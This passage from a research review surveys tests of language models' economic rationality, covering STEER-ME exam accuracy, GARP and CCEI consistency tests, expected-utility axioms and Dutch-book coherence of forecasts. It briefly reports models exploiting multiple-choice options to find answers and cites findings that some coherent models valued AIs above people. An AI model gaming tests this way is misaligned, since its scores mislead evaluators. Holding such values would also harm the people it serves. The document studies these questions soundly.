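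Trying each option is a rational way to choose among four investments, since it finds the best one available. But a real manager doesn't start with a list that includes the right amount. To see what the models could do without the list, Raman and colleagues had them reason about the question before seeing the options. GPT-4o's accuracy on profit maximisation fell from 33.2% to 27.1%. Guessing would score 25%, so its normalised accuracy fell from about 0.11 to 0.03.

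GPT-4o did poorly even when it was shown the options. Arithmetic may be part of the reason. The best two options in John's question differ by 1.3% in profit, so a model without a calculator has to compute numbers like 3.74^0.45 quite precisely to rank the two options correctly.

The team also tested whether models could tell when the right answer was missing. They replaced one option in every question with "No other option is correct." In a quarter of the four-option questions this replaced the right answer, and in the rest a wrong one, so a model that always picked the new option would do no better than guessing. Testing each option and picking the best fails when the right answer is missing. Without 0.44 on John's list, for example, 0.14 looks best, and only someone who knows that the true optimum lies elsewhere will reject it.

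When the right answer was missing, accuracy fell by 20.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 15.1% for o1-preview and 11.2% for GPT-4o. The fall for o1-preview suggests that it also got some of its answers with help from the options. But some models were also reluctant to choose the new option at all, as these figures across the exam show:

| Model | Share of missing answers it noticed | Share of its "no other option" choices that were right |
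|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| GPT-4o | 70.4% | 69.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 74.7% | 45.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.8% | 60.7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 58.0% |

Claude 3 Haiku almost never chose it, while GPT-4o mini chose it far too often. A fall in accuracy on this test therefore reflects both how readily a model chooses it and how well the model understands economics.

In the strictest version, the models had to answer without options at any stage. No model that took this version got more than 10% of the profit-maximisation questions right. The team did not run o1-preview this way because its reasoning text was not available at the time. Lucky guesses account for most of the 27.1%, so the drop to under 10% is less serious than it looks.

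Answer options can also help a model interpret a question. In one example, a bedding company has 820 urban customers who each demand 18.1 − 1.51P units and 384 suburban customers who each demand 75.44 − 8.68P, where P is the price. At a price of 8.4, each urban customer wants 5.416 units and each suburban customer wants 2.528, so total demand is 820 × 5.416 + 384 × 2.528 ≈ 5,412. GPT-4o got this right when it could see the options, which were all in the thousands. Without them, it added the demand of one urban customer to that of one suburban customer and answered 7.944. In the same set of questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 38% to 72% when the correct answer had six digits instead of five, perhaps because a larger number is a stronger hint to multiply.

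On producer surplus, the sellers' counterpart of consumer surplus, GPT-4o did better without answer options than when it saw them after reasoning. When it found the right number before seeing the options but then chose a wrong option, its choice was at least 10% away from the correct answer in 78% of cases.

### Near-miss answers

Many of the wrong answers would have been correct for a slightly different question. Raman and colleagues call these "near-miss" solutions and found them in questions about consumers, savers and monopolies.

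In consumer theory, Marshallian demand is what a consumer buys to get the most utility from a given budget, and Hicksian demand is what she buys to reach a given level of utility as cheaply as possible. For example, her utility might be √(xy), where x and y are the quantities of two goods that each cost 1. With a budget of 40, she buys 20 of each. If she only needs a utility of 10, she buys 10 of each and spends 20. When a question called for Hicksian demand, GPT-4o derived the more familiar Marshallian demand in 51.2% of its wrong answers, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 48.9%. The true shares could be higher, because the researchers could recognise this mistake only when the model reached the correct Marshallian answer.

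This mistake made up a smaller share of the wrong answers from the smaller models, at 23.4% for GPT-4o mini and 15.2% for Claude 3 Haiku. Their errors were less likely to resemble any economics. A better model can therefore be harder to check, because a user who doesn't know the difference between the two kinds of demand would find a clean Marshallian derivation convincing.

In 36.2% of its wrong answers to questions about spreading consumption over time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet discounted two years of income as if all of it arrived after one year. If someone earns 100 in each of the next two years and money a year away counts for 0.9 as much, her income is worth 90 + 81 = 171 today, but the mistaken method gives 200 × 0.9 = 180. Both large models also sometimes used a rule for someone who values every extra dollar equally, and so has no reason to smooth her spending, though the question described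 someone averse to risk. GPT-4o did this 42.7% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 11.0%.

The deadweight loss of a monopoly is the value lost because a high price prevents sales that would have benefited both buyer and seller. Suppose buyers will pay a price of 20 − Q, where Q is the quantity sold, and one more unit costs 2 + Q to make. Competing firms would sell 9 units at a price of 11. A monopolist would sell 6 at a price of 14, although one more unit would cost only 8 to make. The loss is the area of a triangle with a base of 14 − 8 = 6 and a height of 9 − 6 = 3, which is ½ × 6 × 3 = 9.

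Several models instead measured the first side from the competitive price, which in this example gives 14 − 11 = 3 and a loss of only 4.5. Some also treated marginal cost as constant, although it rises with output. Nearly 44% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's responses used the same wrong formula. Among the commercial models, only o1-preview consistently answered these questions correctly.

### Arithmetic, misreading or missing economics

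A model that scores low on an economics question may still understand economics. It may have understood the problem and made an arithmetic mistake, or calculated correctly but solved the wrong problem.

Raman and colleagues studied the role of arithmetic by comparing two versions of the same kinds of question. Output or utility is a weighted sum of quantities in the linear version, and a Cobb–Douglas function, which raises each quantity to a power and multiplies the results, in the other. They also tested each model on exponents alone. Models that were relatively good at exponents lost less accuracy between the linear and Cobb–Douglas versions, with a correlation of 0.774.

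This is strong evidence that arithmetic mattered. The square of 0.774 is about 0.6, so skill with exponents accounts for roughly 60% of the variation in the gap between the two versions. That doesn't mean exponents caused 60% of the wrong answers. The calculation leaves out questions without exponents. Each model also contributes several data points, so there are fewer independent observations than data points. Cobb–Douglas functions weren't always harder. The models did better on them than on linear functions when asked how output changes if a firm scales up all its inputs together, probably because the answer requires only adding the exponents.

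The deadweight-loss errors look like gaps in economic knowledge, because the models used the wrong formula or misunderstood marginal cost. Arithmetic can't explain them, since the hardest calculation is the area of a triangle. GPT-4o misread the bedding question. It calculated both individual demands correctly but overlooked that 1,204 people were buying. The Hicksian errors could have either cause. A model might not know how to minimise spending, or it might know but still solve the textbook problem it has seen most often.

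The clearest sign that models misread questions comes from the first welfare theorem, which holds that under certain conditions a competitive market leaves no way to make anyone better off without making someone else worse off. Applying the theorem requires hardly any calculation, yet Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy was 0.657 lower when the story concerned technology than when it concerned consumer goods such as apples or mugs. With the technology stories, the models often failed to recognise what the question was about. Accuracy on most elements varied much less from one subject area to another.

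Raman and colleagues suspect that wording had a large effect across the exam. The features they could measure, such as subject area, question type and test format, explained only 9% of the variation in o1-preview's accuracy and 44% of the variation in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. They attribute most of the remaining variation to rephrasing, but that remainder also includes the effects of the random numbers and chance.

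Arithmetic was probably the largest obstacle on profit maximisation, because GPT-4o rarely chose the right option even when it substituted the options into the formula. The questions were answerable, since o1-preview scored well even on the two profit elements where every other model was close to guessing. It is less clear that some of STEER's game questions are. As a model trained to work at length, o1-preview could do these calculations, though how much it relied on the options remains uncertain.

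### Reasoning models on economics questions in 2025 and 2026

Later in 2025, Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) tested the effect of answer options on a much larger scale in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, giving 27 models 15 exams with and without options. The exams included STEER-ME, which by then had questions for all 58 elements, and the models included OpenAI's o3, a successor to o1-preview.

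Large models typically scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher when they saw the answer options before reasoning, and reasoning models tended to gain even more. When a reasoning model was right with options and wrong without them, it had worked out an answer and then chosen the closest option in only about 23% of cases. In the rest, the options must have helped in some other way, such as by letting the model test or eliminate them.

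By 2025, the strong reasoning model o3 could still answer 77.34% of the questions correctly without seeing any answer options. The questions covered school arithmetic, science and general knowledge as well as economics, so this isn't a STEER-ME score.

Raman and colleagues also changed their marking in this study by rounding the key to as many decimal places as the model gave, so 0.4 would now be a correct answer to John's question. An answer of 0.439 would be marked wrong if the stored key is 0.44, even though it is slightly closer to the true optimum. Any score on questions without answer options depends partly on rules like these.

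The most recent study specific to economics, *Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026), tested 38 models on 60 graduate microeconomics problems, on topics ranging from monopoly and household budgets to bargaining. Each problem has a single verified answer and no multiple-choice options, so a model can't find the answer by substituting each option into the problem. Akimitsu keeps the problems private to prevent contamination. Another AI model marked the answers, and a second AI marker agreed with it on 97.6% of the answers that both marked.

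Akimitsu also wrote a second version of each problem with an added passage that looks relevant but changes nothing, much like today's wallet price in John's question. The table shows the share of correct answers:

| Type of model | Number of models | Original problem | With irrelevant passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons by default | 17 | 66.5% | 55.1% |
| Can reason, but not by default | 16 | 54.9% | 42.1% |
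| No reasoning mode | 5 | 44.3% | 30.4% |

The models averaged 58.7% on the original problems, and the best scored 83.4%. These scores aren't directly comparable with STEER-ME's because the exams differ. Still, no model tested in early 2025 scored above 10% on STEER-ME's profit questions without answer options, and the best models of 2026 can solve most problems from a harder syllabus. The averages probably understate what current models can do, because Akimitsu ran each one in its default mode. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, for example, answered without their optional reasoning.

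The irrelevant passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points overall, and 37 of the 38 models did worse with it. Reasoning models lost nearly as much accuracy as the others, and the small difference between the groups could be due to chance. Both versions required the same calculations, so models still make errors of interpretation even though they have overcome much of their earlier trouble with arithmetic.

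These errors resemble the near-misses of 2025. When Akimitsu asked for an explanation, adding the passage reduced the share of responses with correct reasoning from 57.9% to 45.9%. But the share whose final answer followed from the model's own reasoning barely changed, from 85.9% to 84.6%. Most wrong answers therefore came with a coherent derivation, so a user would see no obvious sign of a mistake. The passage also reduced accuracy most on the problems the models themselves had rated easiest, by 17.6 points, compared with 6.1 points on those they had rated hardest. Part of that difference arises because a model can't lose accuracy on a problem it fails even without the passage.

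## Tests of whether a model's choices are consistent

STEER's answer key assumed an attitude to risk that a rational agent need not share. Economists who studied shoppers had the same difficulty, because nobody can say what a shopper ought to like. They instead recorded what a shopper bought at different prices and asked whether any single set of preferences could explain all of her purchases. Economists call this approach revealed preference, which means inferring what someone prefers from what she chooses when she could have afforded something else. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces it from Paul Samuelson, who proposed a first consistency condition in 1938, to Sydney Afriat's theorem of 1967 and the testing procedure that Hal Varian set out in 1982.

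### Afriat's theorem

If a shopper buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another, she has shown that she likes the first at least as much as the second. If the second was cheaper, she must like the first more, because she could have bought the second and spent the change on something extra. If her purchases show that she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then she should also like A at least as much as C.

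The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) requires that the preferences a shopper reveals through her purchases never contradict one another. If a chain of purchases shows that she likes bundle A at least as much as bundle B, she must not buy B when A is strictly cheaper. Let xₜ be the bundle she buys at prices pₜ, and let pₜ·xₛ be the cost of bundle xₛ at those prices.

- xₜ is directly revealed preferred to xₛ if pₜ·xₛ ≤ pₜ·xₜ.
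- xₜ is revealed preferred to xₛ if a chain of direct comparisons leads from xₜ to xₛ.
- GARP: whenever xₜ is revealed preferred to xₛ, pₛ·xₜ ≥ pₛ·xₛ.

Afriat proved that a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if there is some utility function for which every purchase was the best the shopper could afford at the time. He also gave a way to check this. The purchases pass if and only if one can find a number uₜ and a positive number λₜ for each purchase so that, for every pair of purchases,

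uₛ − uₜ ≤ λₜ × (pₜ·xₛ − pₜ·xₜ)

Here uₜ is the utility of the bundle, and λₜ is roughly the extra utility she would have gotten from one more unit of money when she bought it.

Suppose a language model has 10 to spend on two goods. When the goods cost 1 and 2, it buys 2 units of the first and 4 of the second. When they cost 2 and 1, it buys 4 of the first and 2 of the second. In both cases it buys more of the more expensive good.

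| Prices | Cost of (2, 4) | Cost of (4, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 10, bought | 8 |
| (2, 1) | 8 | 10, bought |

The model bought (2, 4) and then (4, 2), each time paying 10 when the other bundle cost 8. The first purchase shows that it strictly prefers (2, 4) to (4, 2), and the second shows the reverse. Afriat's inequalities also fail. They require u₂ − u₁ ≤ −2λ₁ and u₁ − u₂ ≤ −2λ₂, with λ₁ and λ₂ positive, so each bundle would need a lower utility than the other. If the model had bought (4, 3) and then (3, 4), the other bundle would have cost 11 each time. The model could not have afforded it, so the purchases would not have conflicted.

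### Measuring the size of a contradiction

GARP gives only a pass or a fail, so researchers usually also report the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI). To calculate it, they shrink every budget to a fraction e of its size before asking which other bundles the shopper could have afforded. The CCEI is the largest e at which the contradictions disappear. In the example, an e of 0.9 leaves a budget of 9, and the other bundle still costs less. An e of 0.8 leaves exactly 8, so the other bundle is no longer strictly cheaper, the contradiction disappears, and the CCEI is 0.8. A fully consistent shopper scores 1.

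A CCEI of 0.8 means that some utility function exists for which the shopper could never have done better while also spending 20% less. Many economists make the stronger claim that she wastes 20% of her money. This seems right in the example, because the model could have swapped the two purchases and bought the same bundles for 16 instead of 20. But in *On the Meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, Echenique (2022) gives another pair of purchases with a CCEI of 0.8 where the swap saves 35%. He also points out that if no utility function fits the choices, there is no obvious standard of welfare by which to call the money wasted.

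The CCEI also does not measure how often someone makes inconsistent choices. In one of Echenique's examples, Alice departs from her usual preferences once in ten purchases, while Bob switches between two sets of preferences with every purchase, yet both have a CCEI of 0.8. A small gap between two models' scores is therefore poor evidence that one is more rational than the other.

### GPT-3.5 as a shopper in 2023

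In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023), Chen, Liu and colleagues gave this kind of test to GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. In each decision, the model divided 100 points between two commodities whose prices varied at random. They used four pairs of commodities: two risky assets; money today and money in a month; money for the model and money for a stranger; and meat and tomatoes. They ran a test of 25 decisions 100 times for each pair. They also gave the tasks to 347 people from a representative US sample.

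| Domain | Average CCEI, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Average CCEI, people | GPT-3.5 runs with no contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.998 | 0.980 | 95 of 100 |
| Time | 0.997 | 0.985 | 89 of 100 |
| Giving | 0.997 | 0.967 | 81 of 100 |
| Food | 0.999 | 0.963 | 92 of 100 |

The model was slightly more consistent than the people, at least in this format. Chen and colleagues then told the model how many points one unit would cost, instead of how many units one point would buy. The budgets were the same, but the model's average CCEI fell to 0.901 for risk, 0.884 for time, 0.698 for giving and 0.894 for food. The scores also fell, to between 0.780 and 0.908, when the model had to pick from 11 listed allocations instead of naming its own. Both changes also reduced people's consistency, but by less.

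Chen and colleagues suggest that the model fell back on phrases common in its training text, such as an equal split, when a format was unfamiliar. But a fixed habit cannot fully explain the drop. A model that always spent half its points on each commodity would score exactly 1, because that choice always maximizes the utility function √(xy). To score 0.698, the model must have mixed several habits or misread the prices.

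### How hard the test is to pass

A weakness of the test is that a model can pass it with a rule of thumb that has nothing to do with the goods, such as the equal split. Spending everything on tomatoes at any price would also score 1.

With few budgets, even random choices often pass. In the worked example, a shopper who picks a random point on each of the two budget lines contradicts herself only if she buys less than 3⅓ units of the cheaper good both times. The chance is 1/3 for each budget and 1/9 for both, so eight in nine random shoppers would pass. Each added budget creates more chances for her to contradict herself. With 25 budgets, Chen and colleagues found that 99.9% of simulated random shoppers violated GARP, so their test could clearly distinguish GPT-3.5 from a random chooser.

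Using only two goods is a separate limitation. With two goods, any contradictory chain of purchases includes two purchases that contradict each other directly. With three or more, a shopper can prefer basket A to B, B to C and C to A without any two purchases conflicting. A test with only meat and tomatoes cannot detect this kind of mistake, which is possible in a supermarket with thousands of goods.

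The preferences that Chen and colleagues fitted to the model's choices also raise doubts about what the scores measured. In all four domains, including those involving food and a stranger's money, these preferences imply that if one commodity cost half as much as the other, the model would put about two thirds of its points on the cheaper one. People's choices varied more by domain, and they gave much more weight to their own payoff than to a stranger's. GPT-3.5 may have been applying one general rule for dividing points, in which case its high CCEI is weak evidence of what it would choose if the nature of the goods mattered.

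### The 2025 replication and the effect of personas

*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) repeated the risk and giving tasks on four newer models, the large GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 and the small Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Two of the 2023 researchers were on the team. In the standard version, the model made its 25 decisions one at a time and could see its earlier answers. In one variation it made all 25 in a single reply, and in another it chose from 21 listed allocations. The table gives the average CCEI, with risk first and giving second.

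| Model | Standard version | All 25 in one reply | Listed allocations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000, 0.994 | 0.999, 1.000 | 1.000, 0.996 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000, 0.999 | 1.000, 1.000 | 1.000, 0.994 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.953, 0.968 | 0.841, 0.756 | 0.853, 0.936 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.980, 0.994 | 0.739, 0.889 | 0.902, 0.916 |

Listing the allocations had sharply lowered GPT-3.5's scores, but it had almost no effect on the two large models from 2025. The small models were still sensitive to the format, so a company that runs a cheap model for routine purchases should not rely on a large model's scores. Wang and colleagues left the change in price wording out of their main variations, although it had caused GPT-3.5's lowest score.

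Wang and colleagues told the models to act as, for example, a male decision maker or a mathematician. None of the personas significantly changed any model's CCEI. But when the models played short games, such as one about dividing money with another player, the personas significantly changed their decisions in 35.7% of the comparisons. Occupations changed decisions more often than traits such as age or gender. A persona can therefore change a model's apparent preferences while its choices remain consistent.

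Studies disagree on whether personas reduce consistency. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) cites Wen (2025), who found that models violated GARP substantially more often when given roles such as economist or biotechnology expert. Andrews recommends keeping the role fixed within a set of questions, since nobody would expect two people to have the same utility function.

### The four axioms with and without thinking

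Tak and colleagues directly tested all four of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, which govern choices between gambles and which budget tests don't cover. The model could always answer "Indifferent".

- Completeness: they asked the same question twice with the options in reverse order, such as $100 today or $105 tomorrow. A model failed if it declined to compare the options or if its choice depended on the order.
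- Transitivity: they asked about every pair in a set of three options and looked for cycles. One set contained a lie that saves a life, the truth at the cost of a life, and silence at the cost of a life.
- Continuity: they offered a certain $20 or a gamble between $30 and $10, and raised the chance of $30 from 0 to 100% in steps of 5. A consistent model should switch to the gamble once and never switch back.
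- Independence: they checked whether a preference for $30 over $20 survived when each became a 67% chance, with $10 as the alternative in both cases.

In the last two tests, Tak and colleagues told the model to maximise its money. Those questions come close to having correct answers, so a failure could as easily come from an arithmetic error as from an unstable preference.

Models that could think before answering had an advantage across model families and sizes. Tak and colleagues mainly used Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, for their detailed work on preferences. When they offered it choices between a certain sum and a gamble without giving it a goal, it switched sharply to the gamble at about the point where the gamble's average payoff exceeded the certain sum, so it was close to risk neutral by default. It also showed little of the human tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains.

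Given a choice between a 50% chance of winning a prize and an undisclosed chance of winning the same prize, the model strongly favoured the 50% chance. This is ambiguity aversion, but as with the urn of red, black and yellow balls, it contradicts expected utility only if the model also avoids the unknown odds when betting on the opposite outcome.

The models' thinking traces (the reasoning they write out before answering) indicate that these answers may not reflect preferences. When asked whether it preferred $20 or $30, Qwen3-8B reasoned at length that an AI cannot receive money and that "Indifferent" was therefore the correct reply, but it then chose the $30.

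When Tak and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to act afraid, it almost never gambled, however good the odds, and when they told it to act angry, it gambled more often, even when the gamble's average payoff was below the certain sum. A second method, which adds a direction associated with an emotion to the model's internal activations, shifted its choices less and more gradually. Compliance with the axioms fell only modestly under either method, though it fell further as the steering became stronger. A few words in a prompt can therefore remove a model's willingness to take risks while leaving most of its answers consistent, and a user would get little warning of this from a consistency score alone.

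### Preferences without time to think

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (July 2026), Buchanan and Foster asked twelve models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Qwen3-14B, to choose between investment portfolios by answering with a single letter and no reasoning. They described each portfolio by its expected return and standard deviation (a measure of how much the return varies). For the models with downloadable weights, they could read the exact score the model gave each letter, and so measure the strength of a preference as well as its direction.

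When one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk than another, every model always preferred it. Ten of the twelve models also gave consistent rankings, without cycles, in at least 96.8% of the sets of three that Buchanan and Foster scored. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest rate, 85.7%.

The order of the options caused more trouble. When both options were the same portfolio, most models put nearly all their probability on one letter, though the choice made no difference to the investor. Buchanan and Foster removed this bias from most of the other tests by averaging over both orders. A user who asks only once gets no such correction, so the order could decide the answer when two portfolios are almost equally attractive.

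Adding a third portfolio that was clearly worse than the other two also changed the models' odds of choosing one of those two over the other, which should have stayed the same. Buchanan and Foster score this from 0 to 1, where 1 means the odds did not change and 0.5 corresponds to a threefold change. The scores ran from 0.122 for Gemma 4 to 0.920 for Llama-3.1-8B, with Claude 4.6 Sonnet at 0.503. The ranking of the options was steadier than the strength of the preference, because a large change in the odds need not reverse the choice.

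All twelve models were risk averse, unlike the nearly risk-neutral Qwen3-4B when it could think. The two studies used different models and questions, so thinking may not be the only reason. The degree of caution varied almost fourfold. Buchanan and Foster modelled each portfolio's utility as

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where μ is the expected return, σ the standard deviation, and a larger β means more caution. Their estimate of β was 0.0031 for Qwen3-8B and 0.0114 for Ministral-3-8B. Consider a portfolio with an expected return of 6% and a standard deviation of 15%, and another with 10% and 30%. The first has a utility of about 5.2 for Qwen and the second 6.9, so Qwen takes the riskier one. For Ministral the figures are about 3.0 and −1.4, so it takes the safer one. Two investors who gave the same instruction could end up with quite different portfolios because they used different models.

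### Whether larger models have more coherent values

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether models have consistent preferences over things much more varied than portfolios, which differ in only two numbers. They wrote 500 short descriptions of events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 models which of two events they would prefer. They repeated the questions with the options in both orders and recorded how often each model chose each event.

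They then looked for utilities that could reproduce these frequencies. In their model, the utility of each event is not a fixed number but varies around an average μ with a variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. If two averages differ by 1 and each variance is 1, the model should choose the better event about 76% of the time. Allowing for variation in this way means that an occasional inconsistent answer does not rule out a utility function.

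The utilities fitted larger models' choices better. Larger models also expressed stronger preferences and had fewer cycles. In the largest models, cycles appeared in less than 1% of the sampled sets of three options, compared with the quarter expected from choosing at random. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherent value systems emerge as models grow. Some of the values they found were alarming, including cases where a model valued AIs above people.

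Ajayi, an independent critic of this conclusion, and co-authors Chowdhury and Lazar argue in *Incoherent Values?* (2026) that a utility function fitted to a fixed list of choices may not predict new ones. They took events from the same list and wrote six variations of each, three better and three worse, to form a ladder of seven rungs. Human reviewers and another AI model screened the ladders, leaving 100. The researchers compared every rung with the same 30 events from neighbouring categories. If a model prefers an event to some alternative, it should also prefer an improved version of that event to the same alternative. A comparison passed if the model never became less likely to choose the event as the event improved.

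| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped every model. Larger models did not consistently do better, since the mid-sized Mini beat the full GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning. Even in the best result, about a quarter of the comparisons had at least one reversal.

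The pass mark is strict, because a single small dip anywhere on the ladder counts as a failure even if the model's preferences otherwise rise as they should. Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge this and use two further measures of the overall trend to help interpret failures. The pass mark is also lenient in one way, because a model that always picked the first option would choose the event exactly half the time on every rung and would pass.

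The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because a model can rank 500 fixed events with hardly any cycles and still misjudge small changes to them. Mazeika and colleagues compared 23 models of very different sizes, while the comparison above covers one family. Ajayi and colleagues also suggest that training small models from larger ones may make the small models more coherent. The trend with size across model families could therefore be real. There is less support for the stronger claim that large models have value systems that carry over to new situations.

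Tests in other areas also found mixed results. *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (Seror, 2025) applied a version of GARP to 39 models that answered five moral questions under 161 constraints. Seven of the 39 were more consistent than at least 95% of simulated random choosers. About two would reach that level by chance, so some of the consistency is real. Seror warns that a consistent model may only be imitating the moral language of its training text.

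Models are also inconsistent when they estimate what a particular person would pay, which matters because some software agents use such estimates to choose on a user's behalf. Suppose a model estimates that someone would pay $200 for one hotel room and $150 for another. It should then estimate that she would pay $50 to exchange the second for the first. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with questions of this kind about flights, apartments and hotels, and found large inconsistencies that no single utility function could reproduce. An agent's recommendation may therefore depend on which kind of question it uses to estimate the user's preferences.

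### Perfect consistency and bad goals

Andrews, an economist at MIT, makes the general case for tests of this kind. Afriat's theorem is a representation theorem, which means that choices satisfy a set of conditions if and only if some objective explains them. Most benchmarks check a few symptoms of irrationality, so a model that passes one might fail the next. But if a model's purchases satisfy GARP, some utility function makes every one of them the best choice, so no other test of the same purchases could show that the model failed to maximise utility.

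This guarantee covers only the data the researcher collected. Another budget might produce a contradiction, so Andrews favours large numbers of computer-generated questions and even a second model that searches for difficult ones. A model can also satisfy GARP but violate expected utility when it faces gambles, because GARP does not require the utility function to weight outcomes by their probabilities. Separate theorems cover probabilities and gambles. For example, a set of stated probabilities is coherent if and only if no Dutch book (a set of bets that guarantees a loss) exists against it. According to Andrews, nobody appears to have run the corresponding test on language models for beliefs and preferences together.

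Developers could use the same checks in training by penalising a model for contradicting itself, without humans labelling the right answers. But Andrews stresses that consistency does not make a model's goals good. A shopping agent that spends a family's whole food budget on tomatoes every week scores a perfect CCEI, and an investment agent that always chose the fund with the highest fees could be just as consistent. The models that Mazeika and colleagues found most coherent included some with values that few people would accept, and greater consistency would lead such a model to pursue those values more reliably.

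Buchanan and Foster showed that a developer can easily change a model's goal. They trained one copy of Llama-3.1-8B to be almost risk neutral (β = 0.0001) and another to be much more cautious (β = 0.0045), and the copies' choices closely matched their targets. Both targets are well-defined utility functions, so a consistency test gives no grounds for preferring either, and the investor has to say which attitude to risk she wants.

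## Tests of whether a model's probabilities are consistent and guide its bets

Expected utility combines preferences with probabilities, but the tests described so far mostly examined preferences. In real decisions, the model usually has to estimate the probabilities itself. Suppose a shopkeeper asks a model how much stock to order, and the model gives a 60% chance that the week will be busy and a 60% chance that it won't. These add up to more than 100%, so they can't support a sound order even if the model's preferences are consistent. Researchers therefore test whether a model's probabilities are consistent, whether they respond correctly to new evidence, and whether the model acts on them.

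### De Finetti's theorem and guaranteed profit

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proposed treating each stated probability as a price. If a forecaster says that a busy week has a probability of 0.6, she should be equally willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if the week is busy, at a price of 0.60. A bettor could sell a ticket on each kind of week to the model described above, collect 1.20, and pay out 1 whatever happened. A set of bets that guarantees a loss in this way is called a Dutch book.

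A set of probabilities is coherent if a single probability distribution over the possible outcomes could produce all of them. In 1937, de Finetti published a proof that probabilities are coherent if and only if no Dutch book exists against them. A tester can therefore check a model's probabilities for contradictions without knowing the outcomes.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, turned the theorem into a measure of how incoherent a model is. Let pᵢ be the model's probability for event i, and let xᵢ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A bettor who stakes bᵢ on each event, with a negative stake for a ticket sold, makes

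profit = Σ bᵢ × (xᵢ − pᵢ)

The bettor chooses stakes to maximize the profit in the worst outcome, subject to the sizes of the stakes adding up to at most 1. This maximum is the profit the bettor can guarantee per unit staked, and it is zero exactly when the probabilities are coherent.

In one of their examples, a model forecast a stock's return on the next day, measured in standard deviations of its recent returns:

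| Event | Model's probability | Bettor's trade | Bettor's cash now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return from −1 to 0 | 0.4000 | buys ⅓ of a ticket | −0.1333 |
| Return from 0 to 1 | 0.3833 | buys ⅓ of a ticket | −0.1278 |
| Return from −1 to 1 | 0.8167 | sells ⅓ of a ticket | +0.2722 |

The two narrow ranges make up the wide one, so their probabilities should add up to 0.8167, but they add up to 0.7833. The bettor gains 0.0111 up front. If the return lands between −1 and 1, one of the tickets bought pays ⅓ and the bettor owes ⅓ on the ticket sold. If it lands elsewhere, no ticket pays. The bettor keeps the 0.0111 either way.

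The guaranteed profit also measures how far the forecasts are from being coherent. Raising each of the two narrow probabilities by 0.0111 and lowering the wide one by 0.0111 makes them add up, and any correction must move some probability by at least that much. If the guaranteed profit were 0.2, some probability would have to move by at least 20 percentage points.

### Fifteen models and a hundred stock-days

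Andrews and Sarkar took 100 stock-days, each a particular stock on a particular date in late 2025, and showed the models the stock's previous 60 daily returns without naming the company. They divided the next day's possible returns into four ranges, with boundaries at −1, 0 and 1, and asked for the probability of each range and each combination of ranges, 14 events in all. They asked each question in a separate session, as if it came from a different user. Including the variations described below, they collected 365,100 answers from 15 models.

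The most coherent model was GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights. A bettor could guarantee an average profit of 0.002 per unit staked against it, and rounding could account for at most 0.00005 of that. The guaranteed profit reached 0.01 on only six of the 100 stock-days. Against Mistral Small 3.2, the least coherent model, the guaranteed profit was 0.199.

Accuracy varied far less. Andrews and Sarkar measured it with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), where lower is better. Scores ran from 0.197 to 0.216, a narrow range that is largely due to the task. If returns followed a bell curve, a forecaster who knew the exact odds would still score about 0.205 on these 14 events, because nobody can predict where a single day's return will land. Squaring also shrinks errors, so a probability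 that is off by 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the expected score. Models' forecasts can therefore differ a good deal in quality with little effect on the Brier score.

The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91 between the two rankings. Some of the models may have seen the real prices in training, which would inflate their measured accuracy.

Coherence does not guarantee accuracy, however. A forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% tomorrow is coherent but very inaccurate. Andrews points out that a model's probabilities can also match how often events occur and still contradict one another. Training a model only for coherence might produce a coherent but inaccurate forecaster. The correlation of 0.91 comes from 15 existing models and might not hold for models trained this way.

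### Irrelevant notes and grouped questions

The remaining experiments used only GPT-OSS-120B, which was unusually coherent. Andrews and Sarkar added short, irrelevant notes to the questions, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" or a remark about having had coffee. Most of the notes made the forecasts significantly less coherent, in some cases by a factor of ten. The most damaging notes were a remark that the user felt optimistic and a guess of around 70% from someone who admitted to knowing little about forecasting. One possible explanation is that mentioning 70% pulls every answer towards it, which would create contradictions because an event and its opposite can't both be 70% likely.

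Relevant information did not always make the forecasts more coherent. Naming the company made them slightly less coherent, and adding a news headline made them much less so. Telling the model to count the past returns in each range and adjust from there also made the forecasts much less coherent, but giving it the finished counts made them more coherent.

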